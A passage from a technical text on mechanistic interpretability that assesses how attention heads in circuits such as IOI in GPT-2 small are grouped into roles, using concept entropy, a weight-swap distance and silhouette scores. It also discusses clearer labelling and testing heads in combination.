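Graded membership is a compromise. *DeAR* (2026), a study of a model that processes both images and text, collects phrases that describe what each head responds to and groups them into attributes such as colour, shape and location. It uses "concept entropy" to measure how concentrated a head's phrases are on one attribute. Heads with low entropy are specialists, and those with intermediate values are mixed heads. This would suit a head such as 10.2 in GPT-2 small, which copies names but also completes web addresses. It would be less useful for 7.3 and 8.10, which may do the same job with very different strength, because it doesn't measure how important a head is to the circuit.

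Researchers can also check whether a grouping is any good without using the published labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did so by exchanging the weights of two heads, first those that control attention (QK) and then those that control output (OV), and measuring how much the model's predictions changed:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Heads that do the same job should be close together. The silhouette score summarises this for a whole grouping. It approaches 1 when heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and is negative when they tend to be closer to another group.

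| Circuit | Random groups | Published classes | Best grouping by either version of the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

The published classes scored higher than random groups in all five circuits, so they capture some real similarity. But with scores of only 0.02 to 0.21, the classes are far from cleanly separated, and in three circuits the AI system found at least one grouping that scored higher. Those groupings were the best of many attempts, and its average results were lower. The distance measure can also mislead. Exchanging two heads that hardly affect the output will change little, even if the heads do unrelated things. Heads in different layers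 may also perform the same role on differently encoded information, and exchanging their weights would then make them look different.

The easiest improvement is to state which inputs a label applies to. Makou and colleagues, for example, labelled heads on their own copying prompts instead of borrowing roles from earlier work. "Previous-token head on IOI prompts" would have been a more defensible label for head 2.6 than "previous-token head". The label also needs to state the measurement. Under Makou and colleagues' unusual definition of induction, the reported scores were only 0.031 to 0.054 on a task that models solve by induction.

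None of these changes would reveal which heads depend on one another. Researchers have to remove heads in combination to learn that, as in the search for backup heads that become important once the name movers are gone. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and 14,950 sets of four, few enough to test on a model as small as GPT-2. The number grows quickly with the size of the set and of the circuit, and some of the mixed sets that Wang and colleagues found contain six or seven heads.
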